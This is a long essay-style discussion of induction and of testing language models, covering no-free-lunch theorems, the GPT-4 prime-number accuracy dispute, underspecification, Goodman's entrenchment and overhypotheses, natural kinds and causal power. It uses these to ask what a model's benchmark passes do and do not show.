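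Computer scientists have based theorems on this kind of counting. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds and uses a learning algorithm to predict which of the other two are tasty. Whatever the algorithm predicts, one of the four possible answers matches its prediction for both kinds, two match it for one kind, and one matches it for neither. David Wolpert proved general results of this sort in the 1990s. If we give every possible situation equal weight, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen cases, and does no better than guessing.

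*Cross-validation*, a common way to choose between prediction methods, hides part of the data and picks the method that predicts the hidden part best. In Wolpert's view, formal reasoning supports it no more than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts worst. In a later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he compares two scientists who use different learning algorithms and argues that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

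The weak point is the equal weighting. Suppose the model passed all forty-five items. With equal weights, its chance of passing the next item is still one half, the same as if it had failed all forty-five, and its chance of passing all five remaining items is 1 in 32. Weighting the completions equally therefore means assuming that we can learn nothing about untested items from any amount of testing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this criticism and add that Wolpert needs to justify the assumption. Without the assumption, a weaker result still holds, that for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

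They reply that most standard learning methods require the user to supply a "model" as well as data. "Model" here means a set of hypotheses the user takes seriously, and the method can be justified relative to that set. The tester can similarly limit which hypotheses to consider. Suppose the five untested items run from easy to hard, and the tester assumes that if the tested model passes an item, it also passes every easier one. Only six of the thirty-two completions remain, because the tested model must pass none, only the easiest, the easiest two, and so on up to all five. If it has already passed an item harder than three of the five, only three completions remain.

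The inference now depends mostly on the assumption about difficulty. That assumption can be false, but it is specific enough to check, since a single pass on a hard item together with a failure on an easier one would refute it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that David Hume confused two claims: that every induction needs some assumption, and that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that every induction needs. The second does not follow from the first. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leaves a regress, because the evidence for a local assumption depends on further assumptions. It is still an improvement for a tester, who can investigate whether these items run from easy to hard but can hardly investigate whether the universe is suited to learning.

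### A collapse in prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. One test had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 821 characters to about 4, and Chen and colleagues suggested that the June version had stopped following the instruction to reason. Paolo Confino (2023) reported the change in GPT-4's accuracy in *Fortune* as a fall from 98 to 2 per cent on "a simple math problem".

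Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found that all 500 numbers in the data were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they point out that a model could therefore score 100 per cent by answering "prime" every time. The claim that the model tests whether a number is prime and the claim that it answers "prime" to everything fit the March results equally well, and testing it on more primes could not have shown which was true.

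Composite numbers could distinguish between the rival claims, so they ran the models on 500 of them. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. They also read the March version's reasoning, and found that on 19997, for instance, it listed the possible factors correctly and then stated that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful", and that the apparent collapse was a change in GPT-4's usual answer.

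Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023 and added composite numbers to the test. On the mixed set, the March version of GPT-4 scored 84 per cent and the June version 51 per cent. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on an even mixture, so the June score is what we would expect from a model that nearly always answers "composite". The March score is too high for a model that always answers "prime".

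The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites between 1,000 and 20,000 that were products of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. Only about 5 per cent of the composites in that range have no factor below 30. If the revised test drew on composites of every kind, most of them were much easier to recognise. The results would then fit a third hypothesis, that the March version recognised composites with an obvious small factor and called everything else prime. This falls short of testing for primality but is more than always giving the same answer. On this reading, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original figures showed no collapse in mathematical ability, though "equally awful" understated what the March version could do.

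### Equal scores from different models

In the prime-number case, people had several descriptions of one model. Rival projections can also be several models that someone has built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data from the same source that the developers kept back from training. The held-out score then doesn't determine which of these models the process will produce.

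The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If β is 0.5 per day and D is 5 days, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day. If β is 0.4 per day and D is 10 days, the rate is also 0.3, because 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The two forecasts agree at first, but the first peaks with about 23 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with about 40 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of values that fit the early data identically but give peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the computer began its search.

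They found the same thing in real medical data, using genetic records from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so swapping one for another has little effect on the predictions, and each predictor used a different selection. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British patients. On patients whom the study classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and the predictors' rankings on the two groups were only weakly related (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). A standard method of selecting variants had a slight advantage among the British patients and none among the others.

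D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of a neural network that classifies images, differing only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random steps in training. All of them scored very close to 75.9 per cent on the usual held-out images. Across applications in images, language and medicine, they found that models differing only in their seeds could behave differently in *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check for a particular weakness.

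This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect every copy of that classifier to rely on them. An underspecified process, by contrast, can produce one copy that relies on a shortcut like this and another that doesn't, with the same score. We therefore learn little about the other copies by stress-testing one. The systems in the study were much smaller than current language models, so the size of these differences may not carry over, but held-out scores for larger models also reveal only differences that affect answers to the held-out items.

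### How to look for rivals

Most of the thirty-two completions of a test record are arbitrary lists of passes and failures. A tester needs the few rivals that someone could reasonably believe, and can usually find them by asking what else the passed items had in common. Four places are worth checking every time.

The model may have *memorised the items*. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list contamination, meaning test items in the training data, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. Using recent items makes this rival claim less likely. For their coding test, Chen and colleagues used the fifty newest easy problems on the website LeetCode. The earliest public solutions to these problems dated from December 2022.

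The score may depend on the *answer format*. In the same coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. The June version had started putting quotation marks and a label around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. The first result had fitted both "writes worse programs" and "wraps its programs differently", and a programmer would respond differently to each.

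*Surface cues* are features that happen to correlate with the right answer, as word overlap did for BERT and ink did for the skin-cancer classifier. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer every time, and counting how often each answer is correct is enough to show how well that would score.

Finally, all the items may come from familiar sources. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists three descriptions of a good score on legal questions: general legal reasoning, answering questions about a supplied text, and recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Adding more questions written to the same rule may not distinguish between any of these.

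For each rival, the tester then looks for an item on which it and the original claim imply different results. For the claim that a model can solve algebra problems, the list might look like this:

| Rival claim | An item that would separate it from the original |
|---|---|
| It repeats solutions it has memorised | A problem that someone wrote after the model's training ended |
| It solves problems only when it can choose from listed answers | The same problem with no answers listed |
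| It solves problems that take up at most four lines | A problem with two unknowns that fills a page |
| It solves problems in the style of one textbook | A problem of equal difficulty from an engineer's notes |

Failing one of these items is not decisive, since the engineer's problem may be harder than it looks. A fairer test would include a few items of each sort, along with ordinary problems of similar difficulty for comparison. The tester also doesn't need to rule out every rival. If a school will only use the model on problems from that one textbook, the textbook rival and the original claim agree on every problem the school cares about.

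Testing cannot eliminate every rival. When the tester runs one of the five remaining items, sixteen of the thirty-two completions drop out, but the other sixteen still split evenly on each untested item. Someone can always propose that the model solves every algebra problem it is given before next March and none after that. No test before March counts against this proposal, but every sensible tester ignores it. Goodman justifies ignoring it by appealing to the history of the words we use in our predictions.

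## How Goodman chooses between rivals: entrenchment

In the last lecture of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman chooses between rival claims using information that earlier theories of confirmation left out. When we make a prediction, we know what we have observed, and also which predictions people have made in the past and which words they used. People have relied on "green" in a great many predictions and on "grue" in practically none.

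### From "projected" to "projectible"

In a 1947 letter to W. V. Quine and Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman said he could usually tell whether a predicate was projectible but could not adequately define projectibility.

In the lecture, Goodman points out that "projectible" is itself a dispositional predicate. The matching manifest predicate is "projected", which applies to a hypothesis if somebody has adopted it and used it to predict. "Projectible" also covers hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. He could therefore try to define "projectible" from "projected", much as we define "flexible" from "flexes".

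Whatever flexes is flexible, but a hypothesis that people have projected is not always projectible, because they have projected many that they should not have. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* compares "projectible" with "desirable", since people also desire things that are not desirable. Goodman therefore has to remove the bad hypotheses from the record of past projections before he can extend the good ones to new cases.

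Goodman begins by defining an *actual projection*. Suppose someone presses twelve of a workshop's twenty copper strips, and all twelve flex. "All the copper strips here are flexible" is now *supported*, because it has positive instances. It would be *violated* if a pressed strip had failed to flex, and *exhausted* if no strips were left to press. A foreman who adopts the hypothesis at this stage actually projects it, because it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted. The foreman need not be certain of it, and it may turn out to be false.

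Goodman's rule for choosing between rivals applies only to hypotheses that have these three features at the time. Evidence therefore takes priority over entrenchment. If the thirteenth strip snaps, the foreman's hypothesis is ruled out, however often people have used the word "flexible".

### The rule

The *entrenchment* of a predicate is the record of how often people have actually projected it or another predicate with the same extension, so French predictions about things that are *vert* add to the entrenchment of "green". Merely mentioning a word does not add to its entrenchment, which matters because philosophers have written "grue" thousands of times without expecting any emerald to be blue. Dorst notes that Goodman admitted the line between projecting a word and using it in other ways is inexact. But Goodman relied only on differences in entrenchment large enough to be obvious without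 an exact count.

A hypothesis such as "all emeralds are green" has two predicates, one that picks out things ("emerald") and one that it ascribes to them ("green"). It is better entrenched than a rival if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than the rival's corresponding predicate and the other is at least as well entrenched. Two hypotheses *conflict* if they ascribe incompatible predicates to the same thing. A hypothesis *overrides* a conflicting one if it is better entrenched and does not conflict with a third that is even better entrenched. Without that last condition, a hypothesis that had been overridden could still override others.

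The first edition had several separate rules for eliminating hypotheses. The fourth edition, published in 1983, has a single rule with three possible results:

| Result | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projectible | Every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden | All emeralds are green |
| Unprojectible | Another hypothesis overrides it | All emeralds are grue |
| Nonprojectible | It conflicts with another hypothesis, and neither is overridden | All emeralds are grund |

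The green and grue hypotheses are about the same things, so the comparison depends on "green" and "grue". "Green" is much better entrenched, so the green hypothesis overrides the other. The same rule settles the conflict between "all emerubies are green" and "all rubies are red" over rubies that nobody examines before t. "Green" and "red" are about equally well entrenched, but people have projected "ruby" far more often than "emeruby", so the ruby hypothesis overrides the emeruby one.

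"Grund" applies to things that someone examines before t and finds green, and to other things if they are round. "Grare" is the same except that the other things must be square. Every emerald examined so far is both grund and grare, but "All emeralds are grund" and "All emeralds are grare" conflict about the shape of the rest. Neither word has been projected before, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. "All emeralds are green" cannot eliminate them either, because a green emerald may have any shape. Under the rule, we therefore adopt neither.

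The same rule excludes the claim that a model solves algebra problems only until next March, since nobody projects "solvable if given before March". It is less helpful with the rivals that trouble a tester, such as the algebra tester's two signs. "All problems with at most three unknowns are solvable by this model" conflicts with "no problem longer than four lines is solvable by this model" whenever a long problem has only two unknowns. Both hypotheses use ordinary words with long histories, so neither is better entrenched and both are nonprojectible. The tester can give the model some long problems with two unknowns, or adopt a narrower hypothesis about problems within both limits, where the two claims do not conflict.

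### How new words get in

Goodman's rule favours old predicates but still admits new ones, which science regularly needs. It eliminates a poorly entrenched hypothesis only when that hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one. Goodman thought that excluding every unfamiliar predicate would stultify language, and he mentions "radioactive" and "conducts electricity" as useful new ones. When physicists first proposed that all compounds of uranium are radioactive, no established hypothesis implied that some were not, so they could project "radioactive" at once. Each projection then added to the predicate's entrenchment.

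Goodman calls a record of this kind *earned* entrenchment. A new predicate can also have *inherited* entrenchment, which it gets from a parent. A *parent* is a predicate that applies to classes of things, including the class the new predicate picks out. In Goodman's example, "army division" is a parent of "soldier in the 26th division", because the soldiers in the 26th division make up an army division. Perhaps nobody has made a prediction about the soldiers of that division, but people have made many about army divisions. "Soldier in the 26th division" is therefore in a better position than an equally new phrase that picks out a random collection of soldiers. Goodman compares predicates by inheritance only when they have about the same earned entrenchment, so a well-entrenched parent can't make up for a large difference in actual use.

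### Marbles in bags

Two projectible hypotheses can deserve different amounts of confidence. Suppose someone draws a few marbles from bag B and all are red. These draws support the hypothesis "All the marbles in bag B are red," but leave open how much we should trust it.

Goodman's answer depends on evidence from other bags. Suppose B comes from a stack, S, and someone has already emptied several other bags from the stack. Some contained only white marbles and the others only blue. Although none of these bags held red marbles, they make it more credible that the rest of B is red, because they support the hypothesis that every bagful in stack S is uniform in colour.

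Goodman calls this an *overhypothesis* of the claim about bag B, and he defines the relation in terms of parent predicates. "Bagful in stack S" is a parent of "marble in bag B" because the marbles in bag B make up one such bagful. "Uniform in colour" is a parent of "red" because the class of red things is uniform in colour. A hypothesis is a positive overhypothesis of another if each of its predicates is a parent of the other's corresponding predicate. If the emptied bags had all contained mixed colours, they would have supported a *negative* overhypothesis, "every bagful in stack S is mixed in colour", which makes the claim about bag B less credible.

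An overhypothesis has more effect when more evidence supports it, so twenty emptied bags count for more than two. It also has more effect when it is more specific. A claim about this stack has more effect than an equally well-supported claim about every bag of marbles in the country, since this stack may be unusual.

The third factor is the overhypothesis's own projectibility. Without this requirement, we could find support for any hypothesis. Goodman invents the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to the contents of bag B. The ships in a fleet are generally the same colour, so there is plenty of evidence that every bagleet is uniform in colour. On Goodman's account, this evidence doesn't support any conclusion about the marbles in bag B because nobody has ever projected "bagleet". Overhypotheses can have overhypotheses of their own, such as one about whether stacks from this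 factory tend to hold uniform bags.

### Putting numbers on the stack

Goodman gives no formula for the size of these effects. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, supply one by treating his marbles example as a statistical problem. They use "overhypothesis" more loosely than Goodman, to mean any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

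Suppose the marbles are red or white. Before anyone draws from a bag, we don't know what share of its marbles is red, so we spread our belief over the possible shares using a Beta(a/2, a/2) distribution. A small value of a means that most bags are nearly all red or nearly all white. A large value means that most bags are close to an even mixture. If we draw one red marble, the probability that the next is also red is:

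P(next is red) = (a/2 + 1) / (a + 1)

The formula works as if we had drawn a/2 red marbles and a/2 white ones before starting, so the smaller a is, the more a single real draw changes the probability. In a stack where a is 0.1, one red marble raises the probability from 0.5 to 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. In a stack where a is 10, one red marble raises it only to 6/11, or about 0.55.

We can learn the value of a from other bags. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a is either 0.1 or 10 and that both are equally likely at first. We empty another bag from the stack and find five marbles, all the same colour. That result has a probability of about 0.91 if a is 0.1 and about 0.13 if a is 10, so the odds are now about 7 to 1 in favour of 0.1. We then draw one red marble from bag B.

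| Other bags emptied | Odds of a = 0.1 against a = 10 | Probability that B's next marble is red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| One, with five marbles of one colour | 7 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Two, each with five marbles of one colour | 52 to 1 | 0.95 |
| One, with three marbles of one colour and two of the other | 1 to 14 | 0.57 |

The middle rows correspond to a positive overhypothesis and the last to a negative one. The table illustrates Goodman's claim that an overhypothesis has more effect when it has more support.

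People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment that Kemp and colleagues describe, participants imagined meeting one member of the Barratos, a tribe on a Pacific island, who was brown and obese. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that skin colour is uniform within a tribe while weight is not. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on twenty members of each of twenty tribes. Skin colour was uniform within every tribe, whereas rates of obesity ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. With these data, the model could predict a new tribe's skin colour from one brown member almost as well as from twenty, but it needed many observations before it predicted that most of a new tribe was obese. A simpler model with a fixed value of a could not use what it learned about the other tribes to make predictions about the new one.

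This clearly explains how experience with some classes can justify a quick conclusion about another. It does not replace entrenchment, because somebody has to choose which features the model records. Suppose we describe marbles as grue or bleen instead of green or blue, and all our draws so far came before t. The model will infer that bags are uniform in this respect too. It will then predict that a bag that has yielded green marbles will yield grue ones after t, meaning blue ones. The calculation also needs a starting belief about a, which Kemp and colleagues set in advance, though they report that their main results hardly depend on it.

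### Luck and circularity

On Goodman's account, whether we may predict that untested emeralds are green depends on which words people happened to use in the past. It seems remarkably lucky that the words with the longest records of use are the ones that suit induction.

Goodman replies that the objection has the order of events backwards. People made many different predictions, dropped those that failed and kept using some of the words in the rest. The words they kept became the ones we now regard as right. If the critic asks instead why predictions that use entrenched words will come true, Goodman answers that we do not know that they will. The emeralds that miners dig up after t may be blue, and a rule for choosing predictions today cannot depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet.

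That reply suits Goodman's aim of sorting inductions, but it gives no reason to expect the rule to keep working. Dorst applies the riddle to the rule itself. A hypothesis is *protoprojectible* if it is projectible before some future date or unprojectible after it. Every success of Goodman's rule so far fits both "well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible" and "well-entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible". Preferring the first because "projectible" is the better-entrenched word would mean using the rule to defend itself. Dorst does not think this is fatal to Goodman's project, and any other rule of induction would face the same challenge.

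Dorst raises a more damaging objection. Entrenchment belongs to classes, not words, so to know that the class of green things is well entrenched, we have to know that past speakers meant that class when they said "green". But everything they pointed to was also grue. Their usage fits the hypothesis that they were talking about grue things all along, in which case the class of grue things is the entrenched one. Goodman presents entrenchment as something we can look up in the record, but Dorst concludes that it is no easier to establish than the facts about nature it was supposed to replace.

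Goodman cannot treat our confidence about what our grandparents meant as a neutral starting point, even though nobody seriously thinks they meant grue. That confidence is itself based on extending examined uses of a word to unexamined ones.

### Conservatism and other people's words

Allowing new words answers only part of the complaint that the rule is conservative, because a new hypothesis sometimes conflicts with an old one. Before anyone had measured very fast particles, "a body's momentum is proportional to its speed" fitted the available results. The formula from Einstein's theory of relativity also fitted them, because it gives almost the same values at low speeds. Goodman's rule would have favoured the older hypothesis, which is false, because its predicates were better entrenched.

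Goodman can reply that the rule concerns what to predict from present evidence, and leaves scientists free to test whatever they like. Once measurements of fast electrons violated the old hypothesis, its well-entrenched predicates could no longer support it. The rule therefore does limited harm as long as people look for evidence against the well-entrenched hypothesis. But it gives them no reason to look, and it takes no account of theoretical arguments for the new hypothesis.

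The rule also depends on whose predictions we count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary culture that uses "grue" and "bleen" where we use "green" and "blue". Its speakers would have a long history of projecting "grue". Under Goodman's rule, they should expect emeralds they examine after t to be blue, while we should expect them to be green, although both groups have seen the same stones. If we count classes instead of words, the rule gives English and French speakers the same answer, but it still gives us and the "grue" speakers different ones.

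Goodman accepted this consequence. He described our choice of predicates as "chance choices sanctified by habit", and he did not think the human mind had to classify things as it does. He also thought his opponents relied on habit without noticing. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein argued that "green" is special because one patch of paint can represent it at any date, whereas a picture of "grue" needs green paint for early dates and blue paint for later ones. Goodman replied that a single patch of black and white cross-hatching could represent "grue". If Barker and Achinstein excluded cross-hatching because people don't normally paint that way, they were appealing to established practice, as he did openly.

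Dorst thinks Goodman could use this reply against almost any proposal, because we can always interpret a criterion in some unusual way that we can exclude only by appealing to custom. But the reply's broad reach is also a reason to distrust it. Any statement, including "copper conducts electricity", relies on its words having their customary meanings, but that doesn't make it a statement about custom. A critic can therefore grant that we need shared habits to *state* a criterion and still hold that something other than habit makes it a good one, such as the natural kinds to which things belong.

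### The dispute with Zabludowski

All these objections assume that the rule sorts hypotheses correctly by our own standards. Andrzej Zabludowski denied this and offered counterexamples in his 1974 article "Concerning a Fiction about How Facts Are Forecast".

The rule is most open to objection where it classes a hypothesis as nonprojectible, since a single rival is enough if neither overrides the other. The two algebra claims show how easily this happens with ordinary words. If someone could build an equally well-entrenched rival for *every* hypothesis, the rule would class them all as nonprojectible, including "all emeralds are green."

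One defence is that a critic cannot make an entrenched predicate simply by joining entrenched words together, because entrenchment depends on past projections of the class a predicate picks out. People have often projected "emerald", "ruby" and "examined", but not the class that "emeruby" picks out. This defence rules out the counterexamples that are easiest to construct. It does not help against a rival whose predicates pick out classes that people have projected, so a defender has to show that such a rival is overridden for some other reason, or change the rule.

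Joseph Ullian and Goodman defended the theory in their 1975 reply "Bad Company". Zabludowski answered the same year in *Good or bad, but deserved* (1975), and *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) tried to strengthen his case. In 1982, Zabludowski rejected a revised defence by Ullian. Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, wrote that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously, though he saw a further obstacle to applying it. Dorst calls Zabludowski's attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant.

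Everyone in this dispute agreed that we should project "green" and not "grue", but they disagreed about whether Goodman's rule gives the right answer in every case. A tester can therefore use the rule to dismiss a rival hypothesis that depends on an invented word, but can't rely on it to choose between hypotheses whose predicates are about equally entrenched.

### Exams for people and exams for models

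"Models that pass this exam can do the job" seems to use well-entrenched predicates. Suppose a firm has given trainee bookkeepers the same exam for thirty years, and nearly everyone who passed could keep the books. Now a language model passes too. The firm has projected "passes our exam" hundreds of times, and its managers wonder whether that record supports using the model as a bookkeeper.

It depends on which class the firm has been projecting. Everyone who passed during those thirty years was a person, so the firm's predictions fit "any *person* who passes can do the job" and "*anything* that passes can do the job" equally well. This is a practical form of Dorst's objection. We can dismiss the doubt about "green" because nobody would have accepted the odd interpretation. Here both interpretations are natural, and the managers probably never chose between them, because no machine had sat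 the exam.

Suppose the firm has also tried three earlier models as bookkeepers and all three failed. "No language model can do this job" is then supported and unviolated, and it conflicts with "anything that passes can do the job" over the new model. If the thirty years count towards "anything that passes", the hypothesis about anything that passes has the longer record and may override its rival. If they count only towards "person who passes", that hypothesis has hardly any record. People have projected "language model" often in recent years, so the pessimistic hypothesis may well be better entrenched. The managers have no good reason to favour the model by choosing the wider class. The cautious course is to treat both hypotheses as nonprojectible and test the model on real bookkeeping.

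An overhypothesis could help, if the firm had evidence for one. The managers might look at other exams that both people and models have passed, and check whether the models then did the jobs those exams are for about as well as the people. Each exam is like a bag from the stack. If models that passed did about as well as people who passed in twenty other trades, it would be more credible that the same holds in bookkeeping. Results from accounting and payroll exams should count for more than results from tests in general, because they support a more specific claim. Evidence such as BERT's misleading success on tests of inference would count against the overhypothesis.

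The size of the effect would depend on how uniform the other results were. If passing models had nearly always matched people in some trades and nearly always done worse in others, the firm could infer a good deal about the rest from a trial of one passing model in bookkeeping, just as one can from one red marble when a is small. If the results varied widely from model to model within each trade, the firm would have to try each model separately.

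None of this explains why the exam predicted how well people would do the job. Most trainees who pass have spent months on invoices and ledgers, and that practice helps them with both the exam and the job. The model may have reached the same mark in a different way.

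## Other grounds for the choice: kinds, causes and background facts

The bookkeeping firm's managers might explain their doubt about the new model by saying that the trainees who passed the exam were all one kind of thing and a language model is another. Goodman avoided explanations in terms of kinds. Most of us would similarly say that an untouched sugar lump is soluble because it is the same kind of thing as the lumps that dissolved. Goodman thought this answer did not solve the problem, since we still have to know which similarities matter. Other philosophers have tried to say which ones do without appealing to how we have used words in the past.

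### A definition that makes stones soluble

After Carnap settled for partial rules, other empiricists went on looking for a full definition in ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Eino Kaila, who wrote on the question in 1939, and Thomas Storer, who did so in 1951. The proposal traced to them replaces "same kind" with a statement about classes:

x is soluble ↔ x belongs to some class K such that someone has put at least one member of K in water, and every member of K that anyone has put in water dissolved

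This works for a lump at the back of the cupboard, since K can be the class of sugar lumps. It also seems to improve on "always dissolves when put in water", because K must have a tested member.

But the definition doesn't require K to be a sensible class. K could contain just a stone that nobody has ever put in water and a sugar lump that dissolved yesterday. The only tested member of K dissolved, so the stone counts as soluble. We can do the same with any other untested thing, so once a single lump has dissolved, everything that has never been in water counts as soluble. If we define "insoluble" in the matching way, we can pair the stone with a pebble that stayed whole in water, and the stone counts as insoluble too.

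Requiring the members of K to share a property does not help, because the stone and the lump share the property of being one of those two things. They may also share a less contrived property, such as having been in the same kitchen.

Carnap had relied on sameness of substance, which is narrower than membership in an arbitrary class. Kowalenko points to a passage that critics often overlook, about a wooden match that burned up before anyone could put it in water. To say that the match was not soluble, Carnap added a law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. Other pieces of wood have not dissolved in water, so by this law the match was not soluble either. If nobody had ever put any wood in water, Carnap would have extended laws about other substances, and he called this extension a matter of convention.

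Kowalenko suggests that such a convention could rest on an analogy, for instance between the molecular structure of wood and that of a substance already tested. He also considers why Carnap did not define solubility by substance. For an empiricist, that would reverse the proper order, because we find out what substance a thing is made of by experimenting on it. The law about substances excludes the class of the stone and the lump, but only for someone who can already tell substances from other classes.

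### Quine on kinds

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the American philosopher W. V. Quine accepted the same-kind answer and tried to explain where our kinds come from. He held that an untested thing is soluble if it is "of the same kind as the things that did or will dissolve" (quoted in van Rooij and Schulz 2021, *Natural kinds and dispositions*). He gave a parallel answer to the riddle about emeralds, that a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of some kind. Green things form a kind but grue things do not, since a green emerald and a blue one may both be grue without being much alike.

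Quine admitted that "kind" and "similar" are hard to define except in terms of each other. He thought we begin with an inborn sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection has made it fairly reliable, because creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they could reproduce. Science then revises this sense. A marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but biologists group it with kangaroos. A mature science no longer uses a general notion of similarity. Once chemists know how sugar dissolves, they can say what molecular structure makes a thing soluble, and they no longer need to compare it with things that dissolved.

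This account explains why the predicates we are used to projecting have served us well, which on the entrenchment account was a matter of luck. It is less useful for deciding disputed cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists support for inductive inference among the usual marks of a natural kind. If we recognise kinds by the inductions they support, we cannot also use them to find out which inductions to make. *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* (1995) similarly concludes that saying which predicates are projectible is largely the same problem as saying which terms name natural kinds.

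Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and identifies the naturalness of a kind with its degree of projectibility. Jade shows why naturalness might come in degrees. Philosophers usually deny that jade is a natural kind, because two different minerals share the name. Yet both are hard, inedible and good for making stone tools, so some predictions carry over from one to the other. We can predict far more about an animal if we know it is a tiger, and almost nothing about a thing if we know only that it was discovered on a Tuesday. If Valero is right, "language models are a natural kind" means only that many findings about some language models hold for others, which is what a tester wants to establish.

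### Does structure replace dispositions?

Quine's hope that structure would replace similarity faces a separate objection from Goodman, who pointed out that descriptions of a thing's microscopic structure often use dispositional words too. For example, chemists explain why salt dissolves in water by the electric charges of its particles and of the water molecules, but to have a negative charge is, at least in part, to be disposed to attract positive charges and repel negative ones. Van Rooij and Schulz cite Brian Ellis and Caroline Lierse's view that almost all fundamental properties in science are dispositional.

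This objection is strong against anyone who hopes to do without dispositions. It matters less to someone who only wants to classify untested samples, because two people who disagree about whether a new powder will dissolve may well agree about the charges in it.

A greater difficulty for a tester is that many dispositions have no single structure behind them. Kowalenko remarks that what makes a glass fragile is very different from what makes a bridge fragile, and even more different from what makes a marriage fragile. "Can solve algebra problems" may be like "fragile". Two models could both fit the description but work out their answers by quite different means, and then the structure that explained the ability in one would not indicate whether the other had it.

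### Causal power

Van Rooij and Schulz keep Quine's idea but replace bare membership of a kind with a causal connection. On their account, a drop of liquid is flammable because it is kerosene, and kerosene has a relatively high causal power to burn when lit. They want the claim to be testable, so they give a measure of that power. Write k for membership of the kind, ¬k for membership of one of the relevant alternative kinds, and m for the response:

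causal power of k to produce m = (P(m | k) − P(m | ¬k)) / (1 − P(m | ¬k))

If 95 per cent of kerosene drops burn when someone holds a flame to them, and 20 per cent of drops of other liquids do, the difference is 0.75. Dividing by 0.80, the share of the other drops that did not burn, gives a causal power of about 0.94. The division matters when the response is also common outside the kind. If every member of a kind responds and so do 90 per cent of other things, the difference is only 0.1, but the causal power is 1, the highest possible value.

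The formula is meant to give the share of unburned, non-kerosene drops that would have burned if they had been kerosene. Goodman refused to take such a "would" as a starting point. Van Rooij and Schulz use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models to show that one can calculate this share from observed frequencies under two conditions. Becoming a member of the kind must never prevent a response that would otherwise have occurred, and membership and response must have no common cause.

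The account handles exceptions well. A drop of kerosene in a chamber without oxygen is still flammable, because it belongs to a kind whose members mostly burn when lit. The account also better explains the problem with the stone and the sugar lump. We put the lump in their class *because* it had dissolved, so its membership did not help cause it to dissolve. The frequencies therefore do not measure a causal power, although taken alone they would give the class a causal power of 1, since its only tested member dissolved.

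The bookkeeping exam fails the condition about common causes, because the trainees' practice is a cause of both their marks and their work. The firm's records therefore do not measure what a pass would predict for a language model.

The formula does not solve Goodman's riddle, however. Every stone examined before t is grue if and only if it is green, so "green" and "grue" have the same frequencies, among emeralds and among everything else. The formula therefore assigns emeralds the same causal power to be grue as to be green. Someone has to choose the predicates before doing the calculation.

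Van Rooij and Schulz admit another limit to their account. It suits kinds like kerosene and sugar, whose members are nearly identical, but fails for dogs, since one St Bernard can be dangerous although most are not. They suggest replacing the kind with a group of things that are all extremely similar to the one in question. That brings back the problem of which similarities count, though a tester with a definite cause in mind can at least say which ones to look for.

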